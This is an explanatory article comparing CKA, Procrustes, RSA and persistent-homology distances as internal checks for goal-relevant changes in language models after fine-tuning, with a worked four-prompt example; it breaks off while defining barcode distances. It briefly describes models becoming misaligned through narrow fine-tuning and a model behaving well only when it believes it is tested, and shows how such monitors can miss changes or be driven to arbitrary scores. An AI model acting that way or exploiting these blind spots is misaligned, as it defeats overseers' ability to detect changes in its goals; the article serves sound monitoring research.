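# Detecting Goal-Relevant Changes in a Model's Representations After Fine-Tuning: Topological Distances Compared with CKA, Procrustes and RSA

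## What changes inside a language model when it is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to make a general model follow instructions, work in a specialty such as law or medicine, or decline harmful requests. It adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and so also changes the intermediate results computed along the way. Some of these changes may affect what the model pursues or declines to do, and behavioral tests can miss them if no test prompt reveals them. An internal check would record the intermediate results before and after fine-tuning, compute a distance between the two records, and treat certain distances as a warning. Candidate measures for this distance include three standard measures of similarity (CKA, Procrustes distance and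 RSA) and a newer group from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how the parts of a shape connect.

### Activations, checkpoints and point clouds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation, or hidden state, is this vector at one layer and one token position. It has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B.

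A fifty-token prompt has fifty activations at every layer, but a comparison needs one vector per prompt, usually the activation at the last token. These models process text from left to right, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses the last token for this reason. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, instead averages the activations at the last eight tokens.

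A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Running a fixed list of prompts through a checkpoint and keeping one activation per prompt gives a point cloud, a set of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, did this for four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used 750 prompts, split equally between helpful, harmless and benign examples from a public dataset of human preference judgments. They recorded the last-token state at five evenly spaced layers, so each checkpoint yielded five clouds of 750 points. For the smaller models they saved a checkpoint every 50 training steps up to step 300, and every 5 steps to examine the start of training more closely. Since the prompts stay the same, a difference between two clouds from the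 same layer at different checkpoints comes from the change in weights.

Each cloud can be written as a table with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate, as in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023). Row 17 then belongs to the same prompt in both tables. Paired measures use this correspondence, so they can detect that a particular prompt has acquired new neighbors. Unpaired measures ignore the row labels and compare only the overall shapes of the two clouds, which means they can compare clouds from different prompt lists.

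### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes the update to an *m* × *n* weight matrix as the product of two matrices of sizes *m* × *r* and *r* × *n*, where *r* is much smaller than *m* or *n*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with *r* = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million.

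LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights differently. In a comparison of reinforcement learning runs, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA moved the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning did and left the model's input and output layers unchanged. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA introduces "intruder dimensions", prominent directions in the weight matrices that have no close counterpart in the original model and that full fine-tuning does not produce. A small change in weights need not mean a small change in activations, but these results are a reason for caution about applying a threshold from one method to the other. Malhotra and colleagues used LoRA throughout.

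The training method also affects how much activations change. Tsatsos measured the cosine between each prompt's activation before and after training, which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The cosine was 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models, which were trained on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger reasoning model. It was at least 0.9998 for checkpoints from reinforcement learning alone.

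### Goal-relevant change and general drift

A goal-relevant change is a change in how a model represents values, refusal or its own situation that could alter what it pursues or declines to do. Values are whatever inside the model makes it favor some outcomes or kinds of conduct over others. For example, some of the test models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Refusal covers the internal distinctions that lead a model to decline one request and answer another. Situational awareness covers how a model represents its own circumstances, such as whether a prompt comes from a test or from a real user. A change in situational awareness could matter even if nothing else changed, because the model could then behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

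General drift is all the other movement, and there is a lot of it. *Delta Activations* (2025) describes fine-tuned models by the size and direction of the shift in their activations from the base model, and these shifts cluster by training subject. Fine-tuning on anything therefore normally shifts a model's activations.

The size of the shift is also not a reliable sign of goal-relevant change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) trained four copies of the small model Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and compared activations before and after. At layer 22, the latest of the three layers measured, the cosine similarity was 0.960 for logical inference, 0.968 for arithmetic, 0.976 for calling software tools and 0.980 for refusing harmful requests. The refusal training was the only one of the four aimed at something goal-relevant, and it moved the activations least.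 A detector that flagged the largest shift would have picked the logical inference model instead. The ranking is rough, however, because each figure comes from prompts of the model's own task.

Chopra also analyzed the same activations with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation using a few features from a large learned dictionary. In this representation, the inference model's similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.557, and features unrelated to the task had changed as well as relevant ones. How much fine-tuning appears to change a model therefore depends heavily on how one represents its activations.

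In other comparisons, too, the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. According to *Safety Anchor* (2026), training on a benign task can move activations farther than training that removes a model's safety behavior. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, then estimated which internal connections the models' performance depended on. The layers that changed most did not necessarily contain the most important connections. None of these tasks is goal-relevant, so the result applies to values or refusal only by analogy.

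Even a change in a direction that concerns safety may be drift. Tsatsos found that distillation turned the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt by 30° to 35°. It also turned 38 control directions by comparable amounts. These were built the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

To remove some of the drift, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) divides the CKA distance on harmful prompts by the distance on harmless ones, and interprets a ratio above 1 as change specific to safety. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 1.25 to 1.50 over layers 15 to 19. Dividing removes drift that affects both sets of prompts equally, but not drift that depends on topic or wording, which also tend to differ between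 harmful and harmless prompts.

Fine-tuning can move the points that represent inputs together or rearrange them relative to one another. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures both effects, using the average movement of the points and the change in their pairwise geometry. A large uniform shift scores high on the first measure and low on the second. In the paper's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning raised both.

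### What a detector needs

A useful distance should respond to the change of interest but not to harmless changes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, call these properties sensitivity and specificity and propose a test for them. They collect many representations, choose one as a reference, and measure how far each of the others is from it, using both the distance being tested and a difference in function, such as a difference in the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations). A good distance ranks the representations in roughly the same order as the functional difference does.

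They judged whether a distance was large by comparing it with the distance between two networks that differ only in their random starting point. They then removed directions from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those along which the activations vary least. By this standard, CKA showed no detectable change until 97% of the directions were gone. By then the accuracy of a sentiment probe had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%, so CKA had missed the loss of information that mattered for the task.

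The natural standard of comparison for a fine-tuned model is a set of harmless fine-tunes of the same model, but it is hard to know that they are harmless. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, reviews evidence that training on an ordinary instruction dataset with no harmful examples can make a model comply with more harmful requests. The control models therefore need their own behavioral tests, even when their training data is harmless.

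*DataShield* (2026) examined models that had become more compliant after benign fine-tuning of this kind, and found that their activations still clearly separated harmful from harmless prompts. A detector that measured only this separation could easily have missed the increase in compliance. However, the activations also trended upward along a different direction, one associated with compliance.

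### Why the standard measures ignore rotation

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying it to a cloud does not change the measure's value. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists the transformations that designers commonly choose to ignore. These include reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting the cloud, scaling it uniformly, and translating it, which means adding the same vector to every point. Rotation and translation preserve the distances between points, while uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor.

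These choices make sense for unrelated networks. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that rotating the output of a component in a transformer, the standard design for language models, doesn't change what the model computes if the next component undoes the rotation. The axes are to that extent arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect two separate training runs to produce the same ones. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, checked this on nine independently trained copies of the small model Pythia-70m. The rotation that best aligned one copy with another was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. Comparing such networks coordinate by coordinate would make them look far more different than they are, and *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) gives this as the reason RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance are designed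 to ignore rotation.

A fine-tuned model, however, starts training from its parent checkpoint's weights. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of Mistral-7B and inserted it into the chat version. After they excluded the activations with extreme lengths, which were fewer than 1% of the total, the autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. This would be very unlikely if the two models used different axes. The transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually far apart.

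Two checkpoints can therefore share coordinates to a greater or lesser degree. McCann compared an early checkpoint of a single Pythia run with the final one, 140,000 steps later, and found a rotation about half as large as the one between unrelated copies. Most fine-tuning runs are much shorter than 140,000 steps.

When the base and fine-tuned models share coordinates, a measure that ignores rotation or translation may discard evidence of what changed. *Narrow Finetuning* subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, coordinate by coordinate, on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then averages the differences. Translated back into words, this average shift often revealed the subject of the training. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced "culinary". An AI agent given these readings identified the broad aim of the training more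 than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. Many similarity measures first center each cloud of activations by subtracting its average, which removes any shift that all prompts share. The shift is not always detectable, because mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed it.

The control directions in Tsatsos's study turned about as much as the safety direction, so a measure that counts every rotation will also respond to a good deal of drift.

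### A four-prompt example

Four prompts and two coordinates are enough to work through each measure by hand, though real clouds have hundreds of points and thousands of coordinates. Prompts A and B are harmless, and C and D are harmful. Before fine-tuning, the harmless pair is on the left and the harmful pair is on the right. In the first change, "gap closed", the harmful pair moves over to the harmless pair. In the second, "membership swapped", B and C swap positions, so each group has one harmless and one harmful prompt.

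| Prompt | Kind | Before | Change 1: gap closed | Change 2: membership swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmless | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | harmless | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 0) |
| C | harmful | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| D | harmful | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |

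## What do CKA, Procrustes and RSA measure?

CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA are paired measures. Each takes the activation tables of two checkpoints, X and Y, and returns one number for how similarly they arrange the prompts. The three come from different fields. Neuroscientists introduced RSA in 2008 to compare kinds of measurement that share no units, according to *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026). Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, a commentary on the field, describes its linear form as the de facto standard in machine learning. The solution to the Procrustes problem dates from 1966, but machine learning researchers mostly overlooked it until Ding and colleagues tested it against the newer measures.

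### CKA: comparing inner products

Linear CKA starts by centering each table, so that the middle of the cloud is at the origin. It then takes the inner product of every pair of prompts, by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the results. The inner product is large and positive when two prompts lie far from the center in the same direction, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. This gives one square table per checkpoint, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, with a row and a column for each prompt. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, treated as long vectors:

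CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries.

In the four-prompt example, centering puts A at (−2, −0.5), B at (−2, 0.5), C at (2, −0.5) and D at (2, 0.5). The inner products of A with A, B, C and D are 4.25, 3.75, −3.75 and −4.25. After B and C swap positions, they are 4.25, −3.75, 3.75 and −4.25. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 18.06 − 14.06 − 14.06 + 18.06 = 8. The other three rows also give 8 each, so ⟨K, L⟩ is 32. The squared entries of K add up to 257, as do those of L, so CKA is 32/257, or 0.12.

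An equivalent formula uses tables with one row and column per coordinate instead of per prompt:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The quicker route can be used to calculate CKA for the other change, in which the harmful pair moves from 4 units away to 1. All three matrices are diagonal. The diagonal entries are 4 and 1 for XᵀY, 16 and 1 for XᵀX, and 1 and 1 for YᵀY. CKA is therefore (4² + 1²) / (√(16² + 1²) × √(1² + 1²)) = 17 / (√257 × √2) ≈ 0.75.

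Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that CKA can also be understood in terms of decoding, as a measure of how well the best linear readouts from one cloud agree with those from the other, averaged over many possible readouts. This average can stay high while one readout, such as one for refusal, changes a great deal. CKA is also biased when computed from incomplete data. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, trace part of the bias to recording only some of the neurons. This is less of a problem in language models, where every coordinate is available.

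### Procrustes: what remains after the best rotation

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one centered cloud to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining mismatch. In symbols, it minimizes ‖Y − XQ‖² over all rotations and reflections Q. Expanding the square gives

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. To maximize the trace, factor XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, in which U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the singular values. The best choice is Q = UVᵀ, which makes the trace equal to the sum of the singular values. The squared distance is then

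d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

This plain version keeps the units of the activations, so it also grows when one cloud is simply larger than the other. The size-normalized version first divides each centered table by its own norm. The squared distance then becomes 2 − 2c, where c is the Procrustes cosine:

c = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

A cosine of 1 means the clouds have the same shape. For the closed gap, the singular values are 4 and 1, ‖X‖² is 17 and ‖Y‖² is 2. The cosine is 5/√34 = 0.86, and the plain distance is √(17 + 2 − 10) = 3. For the swap, XᵀY has 4s off the diagonal and zeros on it, so both singular values are 4. The cosine is 8/17 = 0.47, and the plain distance is √(17 + 17 − 16) = 4.24. The swap leaves the set of four points unchanged, so an unpaired measure would not detect it.

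### RSA: comparing the order of distances

RSA lists the distance between every pair of prompts in each cloud and correlates the two lists. With 750 prompts, each list has 280,875 entries. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* notes that the analyst must choose the distance and the correlation for RSA, whereas the definitions of CKA and Procrustes specify both. A common version uses Euclidean distance and Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank. Tied distances each get the average of their ranks.

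| Pair | Before | Rank | Gap closed | Rank | Membership swapped | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C–D | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| A–C | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B–D | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A–D | 4.12 | 5.5 | 1.41 | 5.5 | 4.12 | 5.5 |
| B–C | 4.12 | 5.5 | 1.41 | 5.5 | 4.12 | 5.5 |

Subtracting the average rank, 3.5, from every rank, multiplying each pair's "before" and "after" values and adding the products gives 12 for the closed gap and 8 for the swap. The squared differences from the average add up to 16 before, 12 after the gap closes and 16 after the swap. RSA is therefore 12/√(16 × 12) = 0.87 for the closed gap and 8/16 = 0.50 for the swap. The swap's 0.50 comes entirely from the two diagonal pairs, A–D and B–C, which are the farthest apart both before and after.

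Because RSA uses ranks, it can miss large changes in distance. Suppose the harmful pair moves only halfway, to 2 units from the harmless pair. The order of the distances stays the same, so RSA is exactly 1. In this example, almost three quarters of the gap can disappear before RSA changes at all. A real cloud has many more distinct distances, and some of them would probably change order, but RSA would still miss any change that preserves the order.

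| Change | CKA | Procrustes cosine | Plain Procrustes distance | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap halved | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Gap closed | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| Membership swapped | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.24 | 0.50 |

The swap scores as the largest change on every measure, but if a model's refusals depend on the distance between harmful and harmless prompts, closing that gap could matter just as much. The scores also aren't percentages. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), which tests whether the early layers of one network can work with the later layers of another, concludes that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, unlike a score based on what the combined network does.

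### Invariances and how the measures are related

| Change to one cloud | CKA | Plain Procrustes | Size-normalized Procrustes | RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Adding the same vector to every point | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Scaling the whole cloud | no effect | changes | no effect | no effect |
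| Other changes that keep the order of all distances | can change | can change | can change | no effect |

Some older measures are also invariant to any invertible linear map, which can stretch a cloud by different amounts in different directions. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Kornblith objected that such measures treat all full-rank clouds as equivalent when the clouds have more coordinates than points. Comparisons of language models usually involve more coordinates than points, for example 4,096 coordinates and 750 prompts.

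The three measures are closely related mathematically. CKA and Procrustes both depend on the singular values of XᵀY, but CKA sums their squares, while Procrustes sums the values themselves. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) connect Procrustes distance to Bures similarity, which is computed from tables of inner products, so Procrustes can also be computed from K and L. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that the same holds for RSA, since the squared distance between prompts *a* and *b* is K*aa* + K*bb* − 2K*ab*. So none of the three uses information about what later layers do with the activations.

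Williams (2025) proves in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that one version of RSA equals linear CKA. This version uses squared distances and a cosine instead of ranks, and it first centers the distance tables so that their rows and columns add up to zero. Without centering, the scores are too high. For three points in a plane, uncentered RSA cannot fall below one third. In the four-prompt example, the swap scores 0.59 without centering and 0.12 with it, the same as CKA. The proof does not cover the Spearman version of RSA.

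CKA and RSA often give similar results. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain scans with vision and language models region by region. The results from CKA and RSA correlated at 0.91, though CKA gave more weight to the few strongest components. Replacing RSA's ordinary correlation with Spearman's made almost no difference.

### Why low-variance features vanish

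Suppose a point cloud varies along two perpendicular directions. The squared coordinates sum to 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and fine-tuning deletes the second. XᵀX then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, while XᵀY and YᵀY both have 100 and 0. CKA is 100² / (√10,001 × 100) = 0.99995, and the Procrustes cosine is 100 / (√101 × √100) = 0.995.

More generally, if the second direction has a fraction *e* of the first direction's sum of squares, deleting it lowers the Procrustes cosine by about *e*/2 and CKA by about *e*²/2. With *e* = 0.01, the drops are 0.005 and 0.00005. Because *e* is squared in CKA's drop, deleting a small feature barely changes CKA. Ding and colleagues explain CKA's insensitivity in the same way, using the singular values of the activation tables.

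The effect on RSA depends on how the points are arranged. In the four-prompt cloud before fine-tuning, deleting the vertical coordinate lowers CKA to 0.998 and the Procrustes cosine to 0.97. It lowers RSA further, to 0.87, because it changes the order of several nearly equal distances. This sensitivity is not necessarily useful, since random noise can also reorder such distances.

A low-variance direction can still affect the model's output if a later layer multiplies it by a large weight, and a probe can still decode information from it accurately. If refusal or some other goal-relevant property occupies such a direction, a CKA of 0.999 over the whole point cloud is weak evidence that fine-tuning left that property unchanged.

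### Tests against what models do

This weakness helps explain why CKA detected the change so late when Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT. Procrustes distance detected it earlier, when about 85% of the directions were gone, but by then the accuracy of the sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 70%.

Neither Procrustes nor CKA was consistently ahead in the larger tests. When both the random starting point and the number of deleted directions varied, the rank correlation between distance and difference in probe accuracy was 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When layers at different depths were compared, CKA was slightly ahead on two probing tasks, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 against 0.86 and 0.89 for Procrustes.

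One of the tests is much like checking a fine-tuned model. It used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same parent on the same data, changing only the random seed. The copies performed about equally well on familiar sentences, but their accuracy on a set of misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances on familiar sentences only, yet the distances correlated with the differences in accuracy on the misleading sentences, at 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. This is encouraging, although distances with correlations of that size would often rank two individual models incorrectly. In a harder test with smaller BERT models that also had different pretraining seeds, no correlation exceeded 0.25.

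*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures on vision models and found that Procrustes distance and linear CKA were particularly good at separating trained from untrained networks. This is an easier problem than detecting the effects of fine-tuning, because the difference between a model and its fine-tuned copy is usually much subtler.

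The broadest comparison so far is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with six tests, 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Two tests check whether a measure tracks differences in models' accuracy or individual predictions. The other four check whether it can tell apart groups of models trained differently, or layers at different depths. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for networks that process graphs. For language models, plain Procrustes ranked fourth, RSA fifth and size-normalized Procrustes seventh.

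First place overall did not mean good results on every test. These are the scores for BERT on the sentiment of movie reviews, where higher is better and 1 is perfect:

| Test | CKA | Plain Procrustes | Size-normalized Procrustes | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Tracks differences in predicted probabilities | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
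| Separates models trained on true and random labels | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Separates models that rely on different shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Separates models with different data augmentation | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Orders layers by depth | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The shortcut test is closest to a goal-relevant question because it concerns what a model relies on to reach its answers. All the measures did poorly on it here, though all scored a perfect 1.00 with an image model, ResNet18. On the random-label test, the two versions of Procrustes, which differ only in whether they discard the size of the cloud, scored 0.86 and 0.49. The absolute size of activations may therefore contain useful information, as Klabunde and colleagues suggest. The benchmark used classification tasks and activations from the final hidden layer, and none of its tests concerned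 refusal or values.

### Changing the score without changing the behavior

A measure can also report a large change when a model's behavior has hardly changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved this for a simple case. Take a cloud, leave a subset S of the points in place, and move all the others by the same vector. As the length of the vector grows without limit, the CKA between the old cloud and the new one approaches

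ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

Here ρ is the fraction of points in S, x ranges over all points of the centered cloud, and D is the cloud's effective number of dimensions, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variance. The formula does not include the direction of the move, and the move has no effect on later layers if their weights are perpendicular to it.

The formula also applies to a single outlier. With 750 prompts, an effective dimension of 25, and an outlier that starts at a typical distance from the center, the limit is about 0.007. A single prompt could make two otherwise identical clouds appear unrelated. Kissane and colleagues found that some activations in language models have extreme lengths, so this problem may occur in practice.

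Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on an image classifier. They moved some of the last-layer activations in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to 0, while one linear classifier still labeled both the old and the new activations with more than 90% accuracy.

They then trained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 85.5% when they maximized CKA between all layers and 85.4% when they minimized it. They also trained versions whose grid of CKA values resembled a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%.

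*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later extended this to language models, training them to have low CKA with one another in the hope that they would learn different features. CKA fell, but the models' outputs remained very similar. Their gradients on the prediction task, which indicate how training would adjust the models, also remained similar. The paper concludes that functional change has to be measured in the outputs.

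Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA, but they advise using several measures, including Procrustes. They note that many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied. They urge particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with many models downloaded from the internet. Outside auditors of fine-tuned models often lack this knowledge and control.

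### The critique from neuroscience

Research comparing neural networks with brains has found that CKA, Procrustes and RSA can also miss differences in how neurons are organized. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, some with an additional objective that made neurons specialize in particular digits. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate. With 20 training runs of each kind, none of the three measures differed significantly between them. RSA was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialized ones, CKA was 0.976 for both, and a Procrustes-based score was 0.950 and 0.941. But a measure of how the neurons were organized dropped from 0.958 to 0.502.

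The networks also behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks scored 31.8% and the specialists 28.2%, a small but statistically significant difference.

This result follows partly from the design of the three measures, which are all invariant to rotation. A rotation can turn neurons with broad responses into specialized ones without moving any input's representation relative to the others. Bertram and colleagues say their findings limit the conclusions the measures can support but do not invalidate the measures. High scores show that similar information is available from two networks, but not that the networks process it in the same way.

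Yamins and Nayebi (2026) partly defend such comparisons in *Contravariance Theory*. They prove that if two networks without redundant parts solve the same sufficiently hard task, and a linear map connects their activations in two neighboring layers, then their individual neurons must also match. They conclude that the choice of measure matters little for hard tasks. This need not contradict the digit experiment, since recognizing digits is an easy task with many solutions. However, the theorem does not help much with goal-relevant changes, because it applies to networks that solve the same task, and a fine-tuned model whose goals have changed may no longer solve the same task as the original.

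### Use on fine-tuned models

Researchers already use these measures to follow training. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small language models, with 0.4 to 57 million non-embedding parameters, and fine-tuned them to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. After each epoch, they compared each model with its pretrained version using CKA. Early layers remained stable, but CKA in the deeper layers fell to between 0.25 and 0.49. The task was harmless, so a detector that flagged any CKA below 0.5 would have raised a false alarm. Larger models, or models fine-tuned with LoRA, might change less.

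Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026) applied all three measures to one model in *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*. They continued training a Finnish version of BERT on medical reports and on ten public text collections, then compared each new version with the original at the input embeddings and at all 12 layers. They wanted to learn from unlabeled text whether the extra training would improve later classification. Some signals from the extra training correlated with such improvement, but they describe these associations as tentative and call for a replication. When they then trained the whole model for classification, the original and adapted versions performed about equally well.

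## How does persistent homology describe and compare sets of activations?

Persistent homology describes each point cloud separately, by recording the distances at which its points join into clusters and form loops. A second step compares the two descriptions. Because the descriptions depend only on the distances between points, they don't change when a cloud is rotated, reflected or translated. CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA are also unaffected by these changes, but they compare the clouds prompt by prompt, while persistent homology ignores which points come from the same prompt.

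### From points to a barcode

The usual construction, the Vietoris–Rips filtration, raises a distance threshold steadily from zero. Two points are linked once the threshold reaches the distance between them. Three points that are all linked to one another form a filled triangle, and larger groups fill in the same way. At any threshold, H0 counts the separate clusters and H1 counts the loops, which are closed chains of links around a region that no triangles have filled.

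Each cluster or loop gets a bar that runs from the threshold where it appears (its birth) to the threshold where it disappears (its death). The list of bars is the barcode. A persistence diagram plots each bar as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other. Short bars become points near the diagonal line where birth equals death, and *Persistence Images* (Adams, Chepushtanova and colleagues, 2015) notes that analysts often treat them as noise.

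In the four-prompt example before fine-tuning, the harmless pair A and B is on the left and the harmful pair C and D is on the right. At a threshold of 0, there are four clusters. At 1, links join A to B and C to D, so two H0 bars end. At 4, links appear along the top and bottom of the rectangle. They merge the two remaining clusters, which ends a third H0 bar. They also complete a loop around the empty rectangle, which starts an H1 bar. At 4.12, the diagonal links appear, triangles fill the rectangle, and the H1 bar ends. The last H0 bar never ends, because the cloud remains one cluster at every higher threshold. The comparisons below exclude this bar.

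| Cloud | H0 deaths | H1 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1, 4 | 4 to 4.12 |
| Gap halved | 1, 1, 2 | 2 to 2.24 |
| Gap closed | 1, 1, 1 | 1 to 1.41 |
| Membership swapped | 1, 1, 4 | 4 to 4.12 |
| Before, all activations × 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1, 4.4 | 4.4 to 4.54 |

The longest H0 bar measures the gap between harmful and harmless prompts. The loop is harder to interpret. It is short before fine-tuning only because the rectangle's diagonal is barely longer than its long side. *Curvature Sets Over Persistence Diagrams* (2021) proves that four points are the fewest that can produce a loop in this construction, and that they can produce only one.

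### Cluster bars and the minimum spanning tree

The H0 deaths are the link lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the points. Kruskal's algorithm builds this tree by taking pairs of points from nearest to farthest and keeping a link only if it joins two separate clusters. The filtration adds links in the same order, and an H0 bar ends exactly when a link joins two separate clusters. Each link in the tree therefore ends one bar, at a threshold equal to the link's length. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalence this way. In the example, the algorithm keeps A–B, C–D and one of the two links of length 4. The other completes the loop.

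The same lengths are the merge heights in single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the two clusters with the closest pair of points, as *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes. Some constructions measure scale by the radius of a ball around each point instead of the distance between points. Two balls touch when their radius is half the distance between their centers, so this convention halves every H0 death, as *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) points out. Bar lengths from two studies are directly comparable only if both use the same convention.

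The H0 bars leave out much of the information in the pairwise distances, since a cloud of 750 prompts has only 749 H0 deaths but far more pairwise distances. For example, four points on a line with gaps of 1, 4 and 1 have the same H0 bars as the rectangle, and only the rectangle's loop distinguishes the two clouds. H0 bars can also depend heavily on a single prompt. Adding an ambiguous fifth prompt to the rectangle at (2, 0.5), halfway between the two groups, replaces the bar of length 4 with two bars of length 2.06.

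Including loops and higher-dimensional holes preserves more information. Beers, Harrington and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fibers of point cloud persistence* that the full barcode can completely determine a typical cloud's shape. This happens when the lengths of the links that start or end bars fix all the other distances between points. But the theorem requires at least two more points than coordinates, so it does not cover 750 prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Studies of language models also usually compute only H0 and H1 rather than the full barcode.

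### Distances between barcodes

To compare two barcodes, one matches the bars of one with the bars of the other. The cost of matching two bars is the difference between their births or between their deaths, whichever is larger. A bar can also go unmatched, which in a persistence diagram means matching it to the nearest point on the diagonal. This costs half the bar's length. The bottleneck distance is the largest single cost under the matching that makes this largest cost as small as possible. The Wasserstein distance combines all the costs:

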